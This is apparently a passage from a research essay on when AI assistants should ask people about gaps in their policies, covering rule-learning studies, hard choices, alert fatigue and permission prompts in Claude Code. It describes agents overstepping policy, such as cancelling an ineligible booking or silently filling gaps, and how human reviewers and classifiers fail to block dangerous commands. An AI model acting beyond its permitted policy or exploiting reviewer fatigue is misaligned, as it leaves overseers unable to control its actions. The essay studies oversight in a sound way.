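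Ten tasks involve one of these gaps. For each, the researchers wrote three variants: a simpler version, one with a different customer or booking, and one with extra complications. The procedure was as follows:

1. The agent attempts the original task.
2. It receives feedback, which consists of a pass or fail and an explanation of what it should have done.
3. A second model, the Policy Agent, reads the conversation and the feedback. It then adds an entry to a store of rules, revises one or changes nothing. An entry specifies when it applies, what to check, who is eligible and what to do.
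4. The agent attempts the three variants.

With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the results on the 21 airline variants were:

| What the agent had besides the written policy | Average success per attempt | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| A corrected rule written by a human | 90% | 87% |

With explanations, success on the original airline tasks also rose, from 66% to 70%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 30% to 72% on the airline variants. On the nine shop variants, Gemini improved from 31% to 83% and Claude from 47% to 78%.

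The explanation made the biggest difference, which is a good reason to ask Lee for more than a yes or no. The human-written rule still gave much more consistent results, so it's also worth having a person check the wording.

In one entry, the Policy Agent overcorrected. In the airline's text, insurance covered cancellations for health or weather reasons. After a correction, the Policy Agent broadened this rule so much that the agent later cancelled a booking for a passenger who had changed his mind and wasn't eligible. After another correction, the Policy Agent limited the rule to unforeseen reasons.

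The human-written corrections are inconsistent on the same point. One version covers "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", while a longer one covers any reason the passenger gives. In one variant, the agent is supposed to accept a "change of plans", which fits the longer version better. The right rule is therefore somewhat unclear.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark designers would normally treat these contradictions as errors in the answers. This gap accounts for nine of the 21 airline variants, and the Policy Agent's instructions include an insurance example that closely matches it, so the 74% is probably higher than it would be for a gap the instructions didn't hint at. The feedback also always came from a source that knew the required answer, whereas Lee might be unsure.

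### The DoubleAgents user study

The ten participants in the study by Long and colleagues used DoubleAgents on two consecutive days. Each day, they had 40 minutes to schedule four simulated speakers on four dates. Their policies, email templates and answers to flagged cases carried over to the second day.

On scales from 1 to 7, participants' average rating of how well the policies and templates matched their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12. Their reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75 (p = 0.02). Their reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88, but this change was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

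The study had no comparison group whose answers were deleted overnight, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. It is also unclear how well the system would have incorporated each participant's preferences from the first day on its own, because a researcher made sure it had done so before the second session. The ratings also don't show whether the stored rules decided new cases as the participants would have.

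One participant said that simulated speakers' requests for funding or a new date had forced them to write policies, and that they could now trust the system to handle such requests. This trust may be premature, because a rule written for one funding request can fail on the next, just as Lee's answer about Tran might not suit Chen.

Participants didn't become significantly more comfortable letting the system send clarification emails without their approval. One explained that these emails usually concern matters outside the plan or the policies.

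Two organisers then used DoubleAgents for three real events, inviting 27 speakers in total and approving every action. Both had first practised for at least two hours on simulations of real candidates. They still had to keep adjusting their policies and the tone of their emails because real invitees behaved in ways the simulations hadn't included.

### Rules that permit too much

People can also write the general rule themselves, and many make it very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, an AI programming assistant that can run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before running commands, and users can stop some of these prompts by writing an "allow-rule" that approves a type of command in advance.

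As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had "interpreter rules" such as Bash(python:*), which approves any command that starts with "python". Such a rule permits nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

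Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow-rule. In the first case, about 48% of active users had a rule that permits almost everything, and in the second, about 24% did.

These figures don't show what the users wanted. A programmer who is tired of approving her test script may write the Python rule without realising that it also covers a script that erases her work. Another may understand this and accept the risk because he uses a spare computer. Both have the same line in their settings. To tell them apart, Anthropic could show users commands that their rule permits and ask whether they meant to allow each one. The figures also don't show how often a broad rule allowed a harmful action. They come from a company explaining why it was moving its users away from manual prompts.

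In auto mode, a classifier checks commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but the software suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code skip the classifier. The rule stays in the user's settings and takes effect again when she leaves auto mode. This limits the damage an over-broad rule can do, and nobody has to work out what she meant by it.

An assistant could also check how broad a rule is before saving it. If Lee types "Zoom is allowed", the assistant could list a few requests that the rule would accept, including a 200-person lecture and a talk by someone who lives across the street. He may then notice that he meant something narrower.

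### Who may change the policy

Deciding one case and changing the standing policy are separate powers. A shop assistant may be allowed to approve an unusual refund but not to rewrite the refund policy. Access control has long made a similar distinction. XACML, for example, assigns policy writing to a "policy administration point", separate from the components that evaluate and enforce policies. One reason to separate them is that a rule's effects are hard to foresee. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that even checking whether a change to a formal policy is safe can be computationally intractable.

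Claude Code has a version of this hierarchy. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators set the default mode for everyone and add "hard deny" rules, which block an action in auto mode even if a user asks for it.

Suppose another student looks after Lee's inbox for a week and accepts Tran's request. If the assistant then adds "Zoom is allowed" to the policy, she has changed Lee's rules, perhaps without either of them noticing. It would be safer for the assistant to apply her answer to Tran at once and save the general rule as a proposal for Lee to confirm. Until he does, the assistant would ask about each new request. This takes some extra attention, but Lee can review several proposals together, and Tran doesn't have to wait for him.

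The system also needs a way to determine whose statements count as policy. PolicyBank assumes that corrections come from a trusted developer or tester, and Choi and colleagues leave mistaken or hostile feedback to future work. If the airline's agent learned from passengers in the same way, one could teach it that insurance covers everything. Similarly, if Tran writes that "video talks are always fine in this series", the assistant can mention her claim to Lee but shouldn't add it to his rules.

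### What to record with each rule

A safe record of a rule needs at least five fields. If Lee's real objection was that the hall has no camera this term, the record could look like this:

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Lee, organiser of the seminar | Nobody can check who made the rule or whether they had the authority |
| Scope | Talks in this seminar with 30 or more people expected | The assistant refuses Chen as well |
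| Reason | The hall's camera is away for repair | Nobody notices if the camera returns early |
| Expiry | 31 January | The rule stays in force after the repair |
| Originating case | Tran's email and Lee's exact answer | Nobody can check whether the rule goes further than his answer |

None of the systems discussed here appears to keep all five. Ripple-down rules keep the originating case, and PolicyBank's entries describe the scope in detail.

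The assistant can check a request against the rule's scope by comparing the number of people expected with 30, but it can't apply the reason, "the camera is away", unless someone has told it which talks need the camera. The reason is still useful because it helps Lee decide when to reconsider the rule. When the rule expires, the policy once again doesn't cover Zoom requests for large talks, so the assistant should ask Lee instead of continuing to refuse. If it shows him the old rule and his reason, he can probably decide in a few seconds whether to renew the rule or drop it.

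One drawback of the author field is that people may hide or tidy up their mistakes if a permanent record links those mistakes to their names, as Li and Zhao warn. If Lee's rule came from a remote talk that he had organised badly, he might leave out the detail that explains when the rule applies. A set of rules could then look complete only because people have stopped reporting its problems. Li and Zhao suggest considering whether to store the full story of an incident separately from the reusable rule, and whether to keep such records apart from performance reviews. The assistant could show Lee's name to anyone allowed to change the rule and show everyone else only the rule, its reason and its expiry date.

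## When people have no settled answer to give

A careful record of Lee's answer is of little use if he had no real answer to give. The case for asking him depends on three premises:

- The policy gives no intended answer.
- The responder has a view about the case, or can form one.
- The responder is entitled to decide it.

The system should ask if all three conditions hold and the answer is worth the trouble. But a gap detector can only show that the policy doesn't cover the case, not whether Lee has a view about remote talks or whether the decision is his to make.

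### Morally underdefined situations

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a situation "morally underdefined" if it is so unlike the cases that shaped people's moral judgements that they don't know how to judge it. One of his examples is copying people's brains imperfectly into computers. This would prevent death and might end most suffering, but the copies might have altered personalities, or might lose their memories and have to look them up as stored images and videos. Few people have a settled view about how much of this would be acceptable.

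Armstrong's favourite historical example is Abraham Lincoln at the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but it was unclear whether the president was allowed to prevent it. Armstrong says this was because the question had never come up, so nobody had decided it. Lincoln claimed war powers, whereas his predecessor, James Buchanan, had held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it. A system that asked the president would therefore have received opposite policies within a few months, each from the person entitled to answer.

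Armstrong thinks the stakes in such cases can be almost arbitrarily large, because some involve both a huge possible good and a huge possible harm. Someone then has to estimate both before anyone acts. People may be able to form a view about brain emulation, but probably only over years of argument, not in the time it takes to answer a message. In terms of the asking rule, *L* (the loss from an error) is enormous, and *q* (the chance that the responder is wrong) may be no lower than the system's own chance of error. A hurried answer could be worse than none, because it would look like a decision. The responder needs a way to answer "I don't know yet" that keeps the action on hold.

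Lee's uncertainty about Zoom may be milder. If he thinks about why he runs the seminar, he may realise that he cares most about the students meeting the speakers, and that would answer the question. Armstrong's examples don't show that people would always find an answer by reflecting like this.

### Ruth Chang's hard choices

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that some choices remain open even when the person has all the information she needs. In her example, you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but still no better than the sorbet. The sorbet and the plain pie therefore weren't equally tasty, because if they had been, the cream would have put the pie ahead.

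Chang calls this the small improvement argument. Write A and B for the two options and A+ for a slightly improved version of A:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, B could replace A in line 2. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts line 3. So A is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to B. Chang calls such options "on a par". They are still comparable, since a large enough change to one makes it better or worse than the other. For instance, a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie.

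An assistant could try this test on Lee. Suppose he can't decide whether Tran should visit or give the talk over Zoom. The assistant asks whether he would choose Zoom if Tran stayed online for an extra ten minutes to answer questions. If that settles it, the two options were nearly equal and either would have been fine, but if he still can't choose, they weren't equal.

The test can't show why Lee is torn, though. He may not know how well a video talk works in a full hall, and he wouldn't learn that from ten more minutes of questions. Chang uses desserts as her example because people have authority over what tastes better to them, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. She argues that people can also be sure enough of their judgments in other cases, but the only evidence an assistant has is Lee's hesitation.

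Other philosophers explain the same pattern by vagueness. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2023) recounts an example from John Broome, who imagines a row of churches ordered by how impressive they are. Some are more impressive than Stonehenge and some are less. For those in between, it is indeterminate whether they are more impressive.

The choice of theory affects whether a machine may decide by flipping a coin. In her chapter *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang says that if the options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, nothing about them forbids a machine from flipping a coin. In a hard choice, she thinks, the options themselves never make a coin flip permissible. She therefore proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person at that point.

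*Hard Choices* explains what the person should then do. She can commit or drift, and Chang counts both as rational. Committing means putting her will behind some feature of one option. Someone torn between philosophy and law might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives her a new reason to choose it. She would be drifting if, for instance, she went to law school because it would please her parents, without standing behind that reason.

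It wouldn't be enough for the machine to predict the commitment. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang accepts that machines can make such predictions, but she says the machine's values and the person's will diverge if the person never commits.

### What recognising a hard choice would take

A system that gives every option a single score cannot represent two options as being on a par, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Parity also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. For example, pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that a machine would need training data about pairs of options. For 100 options, that means 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 scores. Chang is now working on the problem in a publicly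 funded project, which Oxford's Faculty of Law describes in *The Parity Model*.

Even with a perfect detector, the asking rule would give little support to Chang's proposal. If a visit and a Zoom talk are on a par, neither is worse for the seminar, so a guess loses nothing and *L* is zero. Chang wants the machine to ask Lee because she thinks that people make themselves into particular agents by what they do in hard choices, and that a machine that chooses for them takes this away.

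Someone who cares only about how the seminar goes has no reason to ask the question. The question could also come up very often, since Chang says that hard choices can include what to have for dessert and which toaster oven to buy. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest a simpler solution that they think deserves a closer look, which is to treat both options as good enough and pick one. That seems right for toasters, but Chang's position is much more plausible for a choice that shapes somebody's life, such as a career.

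### Creating a value instead of reporting one

One objection is that the system asked in order to learn what Lee values. If he decides on the spot, the system learns nothing from his answer about the values he had before, and he might have committed to the opposite on another day. It also seems strange that a person could make an option the right one just by choosing it.

Chang accepts that a commitment creates a reason, much as stipulating a word's meaning gives it that meaning, and she doesn't see this as a defect. She argues that if all reasons came from outside us, being rational would only mean discovering what they require and obeying. If they all came from the will, as some followers of Kant hold, people could give themselves reasons to maim and murder. In her view, the will can add reasons when those a person already has are on a par. Lee's commitment can tip the balance towards Zoom,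 but it couldn't justify insulting Tran.

This reply works fairly well for a single choice. It is less helpful if the assistant turns the answer into a rule, because Chang also says that commitments don't bind people in the future. Someone can undo one a moment later if she can no longer stand behind it. But the assistant would apply Lee's answer to Michael Chen next week. And if Lee merely drifted, for example by accepting whatever the assistant had drafted, the rule isn't based on a commitment. The policy would contain the same line whether Lee committed or drifted. The assistant could ask Lee to mark close calls, and give the resulting rules an early expiry date.

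Commitments can also lead to new questions. Suppose Lee commits to preferring visits over Zoom talks, and Tran then offers a Zoom talk plus a separate online session with the students. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that a person who has settled the choice between two options may find that an improved version of the rejected one is again neither better nor worse than the one they chose. Lee's rule covers plain Zoom talks, but he has to think again about Tran's new offer.

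### Whose answer counts

Even if Lee has a firm view, he may not be the right person to ask. Chang describes commitments as solo activities that give reasons to the person who makes them, but a policy usually affects other people too. For example, if Lee accepts Zoom, the students lose their lunch with Tran.

Laitinen and Sahlgren ask which humans could commit on a robot's behalf. If the designers programmed it always to choose one option over another, the robot would no longer treat the choice as hard, and it is unclear whether the designers have the right to make that choice. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare this to a meeting, where nobody can make the group's decision for it in advance. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election, but that doesn't make the result the voters' decision.

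Users are better placed to answer, at least in their own affairs. Laitinen and Sahlgren object that the choices of a fully autonomous robot aren't its user's choices. They allow one exception, a delivery robot that stops and phones its user, and note that this limits how autonomous the robot can be. A system that halts and asks has the same limit, so their objection mostly doesn't apply to it. They add that people whose lives a machine affects, such as those around a self-driving car, should perhaps have a say as well.

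The problem is more serious in public decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* doubts that there is always an objective answer to whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. Suppose a hospital's AI system asks whichever doctor is on duty. On Chang's account, the doctor's commitment to one option gives her a reason to choose it, but it is hard to see why it should give a reason to a patient who loses treatment as a result. The next doctor might also commit to the other option, so the policy would change from one shift to the next.

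John Danaher argues instead, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that in such cases it can sometimes be welcome when a machine's decision leaves no human clearly responsible. This could spare the doctor a terrible choice, but somebody still has to set a policy for how the machine chooses between patients.

Asking several people and counting votes doesn't always help either. Suppose Lee runs the seminar with two colleagues, Ana and Ben, and they rank the options for Tran as follows:

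| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Zoom | Visit | Postpone |
| Ana | Visit | Postpone | Zoom |
| Ben | Postpone | Zoom | Visit |

Two of the three people prefer Zoom to a visit, two prefer a visit to postponing, and two prefer postponing to Zoom. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the assistant holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. The assistant would therefore in effect make the decision by choosing the order of the votes.

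Naming one person in advance to decide when the others disagree is simpler. The assistant can collect everyone's views and pass them to that person, including where they disagree. It should not treat the first reply as the group's answer, because that lets whoever replies fastest set the policy.

### Letting the system extend the policy

If people have no answer ready, the system could work one out for itself. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, study what an agent would need to know to do this well. They focus on new situations in which no available action satisfies every rule, order and norm. Their outline has five steps:

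1. Recognise that the conflict is new.
2. Work out what kind of conflict it is.
3. Look for information that might bear on it.
4. Propose several courses of action, evaluate them and select one.
5. Carry it out and monitor whether it resolves the conflict.

In one simulation, an autonomous ship has urgent orders to return to port. With 20 nautical miles to go, it discovers that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles safely. An agent that only weighs the value of a rescue against the value of reaching port will sometimes head for port even after spotting the sailor. Most people would find this appalling, because they regard rescue as a duty once someone is in sight. The researchers therefore tried a policy that gives up the search when fuel runs low but never abandons a sailor it has spotted. Over 1,000 simulated cases, it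 performed nearly as well as the best compromise from weighing the two values.

In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the agent can protect only one. A recent memo from command says that merchant ships of all sizes are now getting water cannons. An agent that ignores the memo wastes its effort on ships that could have defended themselves. The agent also has to judge the source, since a random social media post with the same claim would deserve less trust.

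These examples reasonably support letting a system extend its policy when there is no time to ask and people would largely agree on the answer. Jones and colleagues didn't survey anyone about what the ship should do because they considered the scenarios straightforward. They also assumed the agent already had the relevant knowledge. None of the ten earlier approaches they compared fully met all seven of their knowledge requirements.

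The ship's orders left out the duty to rescue a sailor in sight, but people already agreed on that duty. People have no settled view about imperfect brain emulations. The same five steps would still produce an answer, but a system that acted on it without telling anyone would be silently filling the gap, just with more elaborate reasoning.

A system could also choose whatever changes least or is easiest to reverse. For Tran, that means telling her she will hear by Friday. But some situations have no neutral option. Buchanan's restraint, for example, was itself a policy on secession. In the ship simulation, a 95% safety margin reduced rescues no matter how much weight the agent gave to saving the sailor.

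### French judges and the silence of the law

From 1790, French judges who were in doubt about a law, or found that there was none, could refer the question to the legislature, which wrote the laws. *Origins of Référé Législatif* traces the idea to Roman law and an ordinance of Louis XIV. Referral was optional in cases of doubt, but compulsory after certain repeated conflicts between the lower courts and the Tribunal de cassation, which could annul their judgments.

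The Civil Code of 1804 took the opposite approach. Under Article 4, which Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces from the original edition, the state may prosecute a judge who refuses to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. The commission that drafted the code had explained its objections to referral three years earlier. Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues, in *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code* (1801), gave four main reasons:

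- Delay: the parties had to wait for the legislature.
- Fairness: a law made for one dispute applies to events that have already happened, and people may suspect it of favouring one side.
- Accountability: a higher court can overturn a judge's decision, and the state can prosecute a judge who abuses his authority, whereas the legislature answers to nobody.
- Volume: the legislature would have to make new laws every day, and private interests would distract it from the general good.

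They also complained that courts had been sending cases away whenever they lacked a law or found the law obscure. They had written the replacement themselves, and they gave no figures for how many cases courts referred or how long the parties waited. But their objections are specific, and two of them, delay and volume, apply to any system that asks too often.

Portalis and his colleagues wanted judges to fill gaps in civil law but not in criminal law. When two people disagree about a piece of property, for example, someone has to settle the dispute, so if no law covers it, the judge should turn to custom, earlier rulings or equity. Criminal law has an intentional closure rule. The state may punish only what a law already forbids, so if no law forbids an act, there is nothing to judge.

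Article 5 adds that judges may not lay down general rules when they decide a case. The judge settles the dispute, and the legislature, which can learn from the courts' decisions, keeps the power to make general law. Monitor works similarly if the assistant sends Tran a provisional reply and leaves the rule about Zoom to Lee.

The comparison fails in several respects. A legislature is slow and remote from the dispute, while Lee can often answer within a day and knows the seminar well. The assistant also usually asks before it acts, so his answer needn't apply retroactively. Many of the assistant's tasks can wait for an answer, whereas a court must resolve the disputes before it.

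The argument from accountability may even support the opposite conclusion. The commission trusted judges because they were trained, consulted one another and faced appeal and prosecution. An AI assistant does not face prosecution, and Tran cannot appeal to a court against its reply. If it has misjudged what Lee would want, other copies of the same model may be making the same mistake for other organisers, whereas a judge's error affects only the parties in one case unless other courts follow it.

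## Alert fatigue: why people stop reading the questions

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention to questions or warnings as these become frequent and mostly unimportant. The French commission feared that a legislature would receive more questions than it could answer, but Lee might keep answering questions after he has stopped reading them. If he approves an email to Tran without reading it, the damage is limited to that email, whereas if he approves a drafted rule that way, the assistant will apply it to later speakers and record that he chose it.

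### Habituation, overload and rational neglect

People can stop reading the questions because of habituation, the tendency to respond less and less to something that keeps recurring. Someone who has clicked "Accept" on forty questions that looked the same may click it on the next one without reading it. This can happen even if they have plenty of time and every question matters.

Overload means the person has more questions than they have time to answer. If Lee has 20 minutes and 60 questions that take a minute each, he has to skip or rush most of them, however alert he is. Waymo's remote workers probably had this problem during the San Francisco blackout.

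People may also ignore questions for a good reason (rational neglect). Suppose Lee reads his first 50 questions carefully and finds that only eight needed him. He may conclude that the next one probably isn't worth his time, and he may be right.

Habit, overload and rational neglect all produce the same log of quick approvals, but they need different remedies. A new layout might interrupt a habit, but it wouldn't give Lee more time. A second organiser would help with overload, but would soon ignore pointless questions too. A more accurate detector would help with rational neglect, and probably with the other two, because it would send fewer questions.

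Alert fatigue was a problem in other fields long before AI agents. Doctors learn to dismiss some of the drug interaction warnings in hospital software, as web users do with browser warnings about unsafe sites and security analysts do with alerts about possible break-ins. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce attention, and that a warning's appearance affects how people respond. Android users also paid limited attention to permission requests and had trouble understanding them. These results may not fully apply to policy questions, because people only have to decide whether to continue when they see a browser warning, but may have to write a rule to answer a policy question.

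### Why most questions can be false alarms

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 cases, of which 100 are undefined. Its detector catches 95% of the undefined cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Covered by the policy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Lee gets 590 questions, of which only 95, or 16%, are about real gaps. The detector wrongly flags just 5% of covered cases, but there are 99 covered cases for every undefined one, so most of the questions are false alarms.

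The detector in DoubleAgents classified 93% of its test emails correctly, but half of those emails were edge cases. If it is equally accurate on edge cases and ordinary emails, and only one email in 100 is an edge case, 10,000 emails would produce 93 real questions and 693 false alarms, so only 12% of Lee's questions would be real.

Whether Lee should read the questions depends on how much a careful answer saves. With the figures from the asking rule, reading a question costs $3 of his attention. A careful answer to a real question saves $4 if it settles one case and $40 if it settles ten. If only 16% of the questions are real, reading one saves an average of $0.64 when it affects one case and $6.44 when it affects ten. Lee should ignore the first kind and read the second, but he can only do this if he can tell them apart at a glance. If they look the same, he may ignore both.

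A higher catch rate would hardly increase the share of questions that are real. If the detector caught all 100 undefined cases but still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, 17% of the questions would be real. If it still caught 95 but wrongly flagged only 1%, Lee would get 194 questions and 49% would be real.

### The study with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure shows that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a user who studies every one will also approve 97%. To find out whether people read the prompts, a researcher has to include a command that they should refuse.

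Anthropic reported a study of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and paid them. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

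Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a refusal from either a human tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone.

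Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The company was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers had little reason to protect a computer that held none of their own work, and they may have guessed that nothing could go wrong, but knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The decline over a session is also uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

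Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or they may not have understood the command. Asking fewer questions per session might therefore help less than the drop from 17% to 5% suggests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These sessions are more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

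### What users report about their own habits

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

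The interviews suggest that all three causes contribute. One person worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, which sounds like habituation. Another had three hours to deliver something and didn't intend to read anything. Others paid less attention when the agent worked in an isolated environment, which is reasonable if the agent can do little damage there.

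People also pay more attention to some requests than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A question about a real policy gap should often be unexpected, so people might be more likely to notice it.

Developers who review an agent's code closely may still click through the prompts that appear while the agent is writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who closely review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

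Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but a survey like this can't show what caused it.

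Developers do want agents to ask some questions. In the same survey, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Lee's assistant is in a situation similar to the second when it asks about Zoom. But developers might not read such questions carefully after the first fifty.

Public reports show what can happen when review fails. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 reports about coding agents that damaged or exposed files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

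The second problem is that some prompts leave out what the user needs to judge the request. A prompt might ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even an alert user can't tell from the prompt whether it's safe to run. Prompts like this could also cause fatigue, because users learn that reading them doesn't help them decide. The 290 reports can't show how common either problem is, since people rarely post about a prompt that worked.

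Some users stop the questions altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Many others have written very broad allow-rules. A designer who studies only how people answer prompts will miss the users who no longer see them.

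### Whether people read rarer questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference might mean that people read questions that are rarer and more important. A plan is written in ordinary language, and approving it affects everything that follows. Policy questions share these features, so if this explanation is right, people may read them too.

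But the figures don't prove it. A plan contains many decisions, so it gives the user more to object to than a single command. Rejecting a plan may also be a normal way to ask for changes before work starts. Users who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with. A better test would insert a harmful step into some plans and count how many users notice it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment that gives some reason for doubt. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant during a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

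| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and sends the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets four standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

With the model's help, people got 10 prompts instead of 18, and 7 of the 10 were about unrequested actions. They still didn't block more of these actions than people who saw all 18 prompts. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for the other group, but this may simply be because more of their prompts were hard to decide.

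The experiment didn't test fatigue. It took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts are probably too few to wear anyone out. Someone who approved an unrequested action may also have been paying attention. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it offered.

The results for standing rules are more worrying for a system meant to turn answers into policy. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about unrequested actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among those who decided on every action. The groups aren't fully comparable, because people with rules got a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". If Lee responds in the same way, a policy question won't reduce the number of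 later questions, because he will tell the assistant to ask him each time.

### A model of limited capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to study how many questions a system should ask a person who tires. A program called a guard assigns a risk score to each of 125 actions by a coding agent. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The escalation rate is the share that goes to the reviewer. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, meaning they require approval or should never run.

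A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the reviewer approves it by mistake. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that she catches a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If it is 25, she makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews. After that her reliability falls by 0.02 per review, so it is 0.9 at the 30th review and 0.5 at the 50th. It reaches 0.2 at the 65th and stays there. The simulation gave these results:

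| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer who never tired would catch every dangerous action if the guard sent her everything. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, it is better to let the guard decide roughly a third of the actions alone. The guard will make some mistakes, but the reviewer will be fresher for the actions it does send her.

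Most of the remaining errors come from her limited capacity. If a perfect guard sent her only the 83 dangerous actions, she would still miss about 31 of them, or 37%, by the formula, because she would be past her capacity after the first 25. She misses 42% with the real guard, so improving the guard alone would achieve little here.

Turan stresses that the decline in reliability is assumed, not measured. The finding that asking about everything is worse than asking about some things follows directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one takes breaks and goes home at night.

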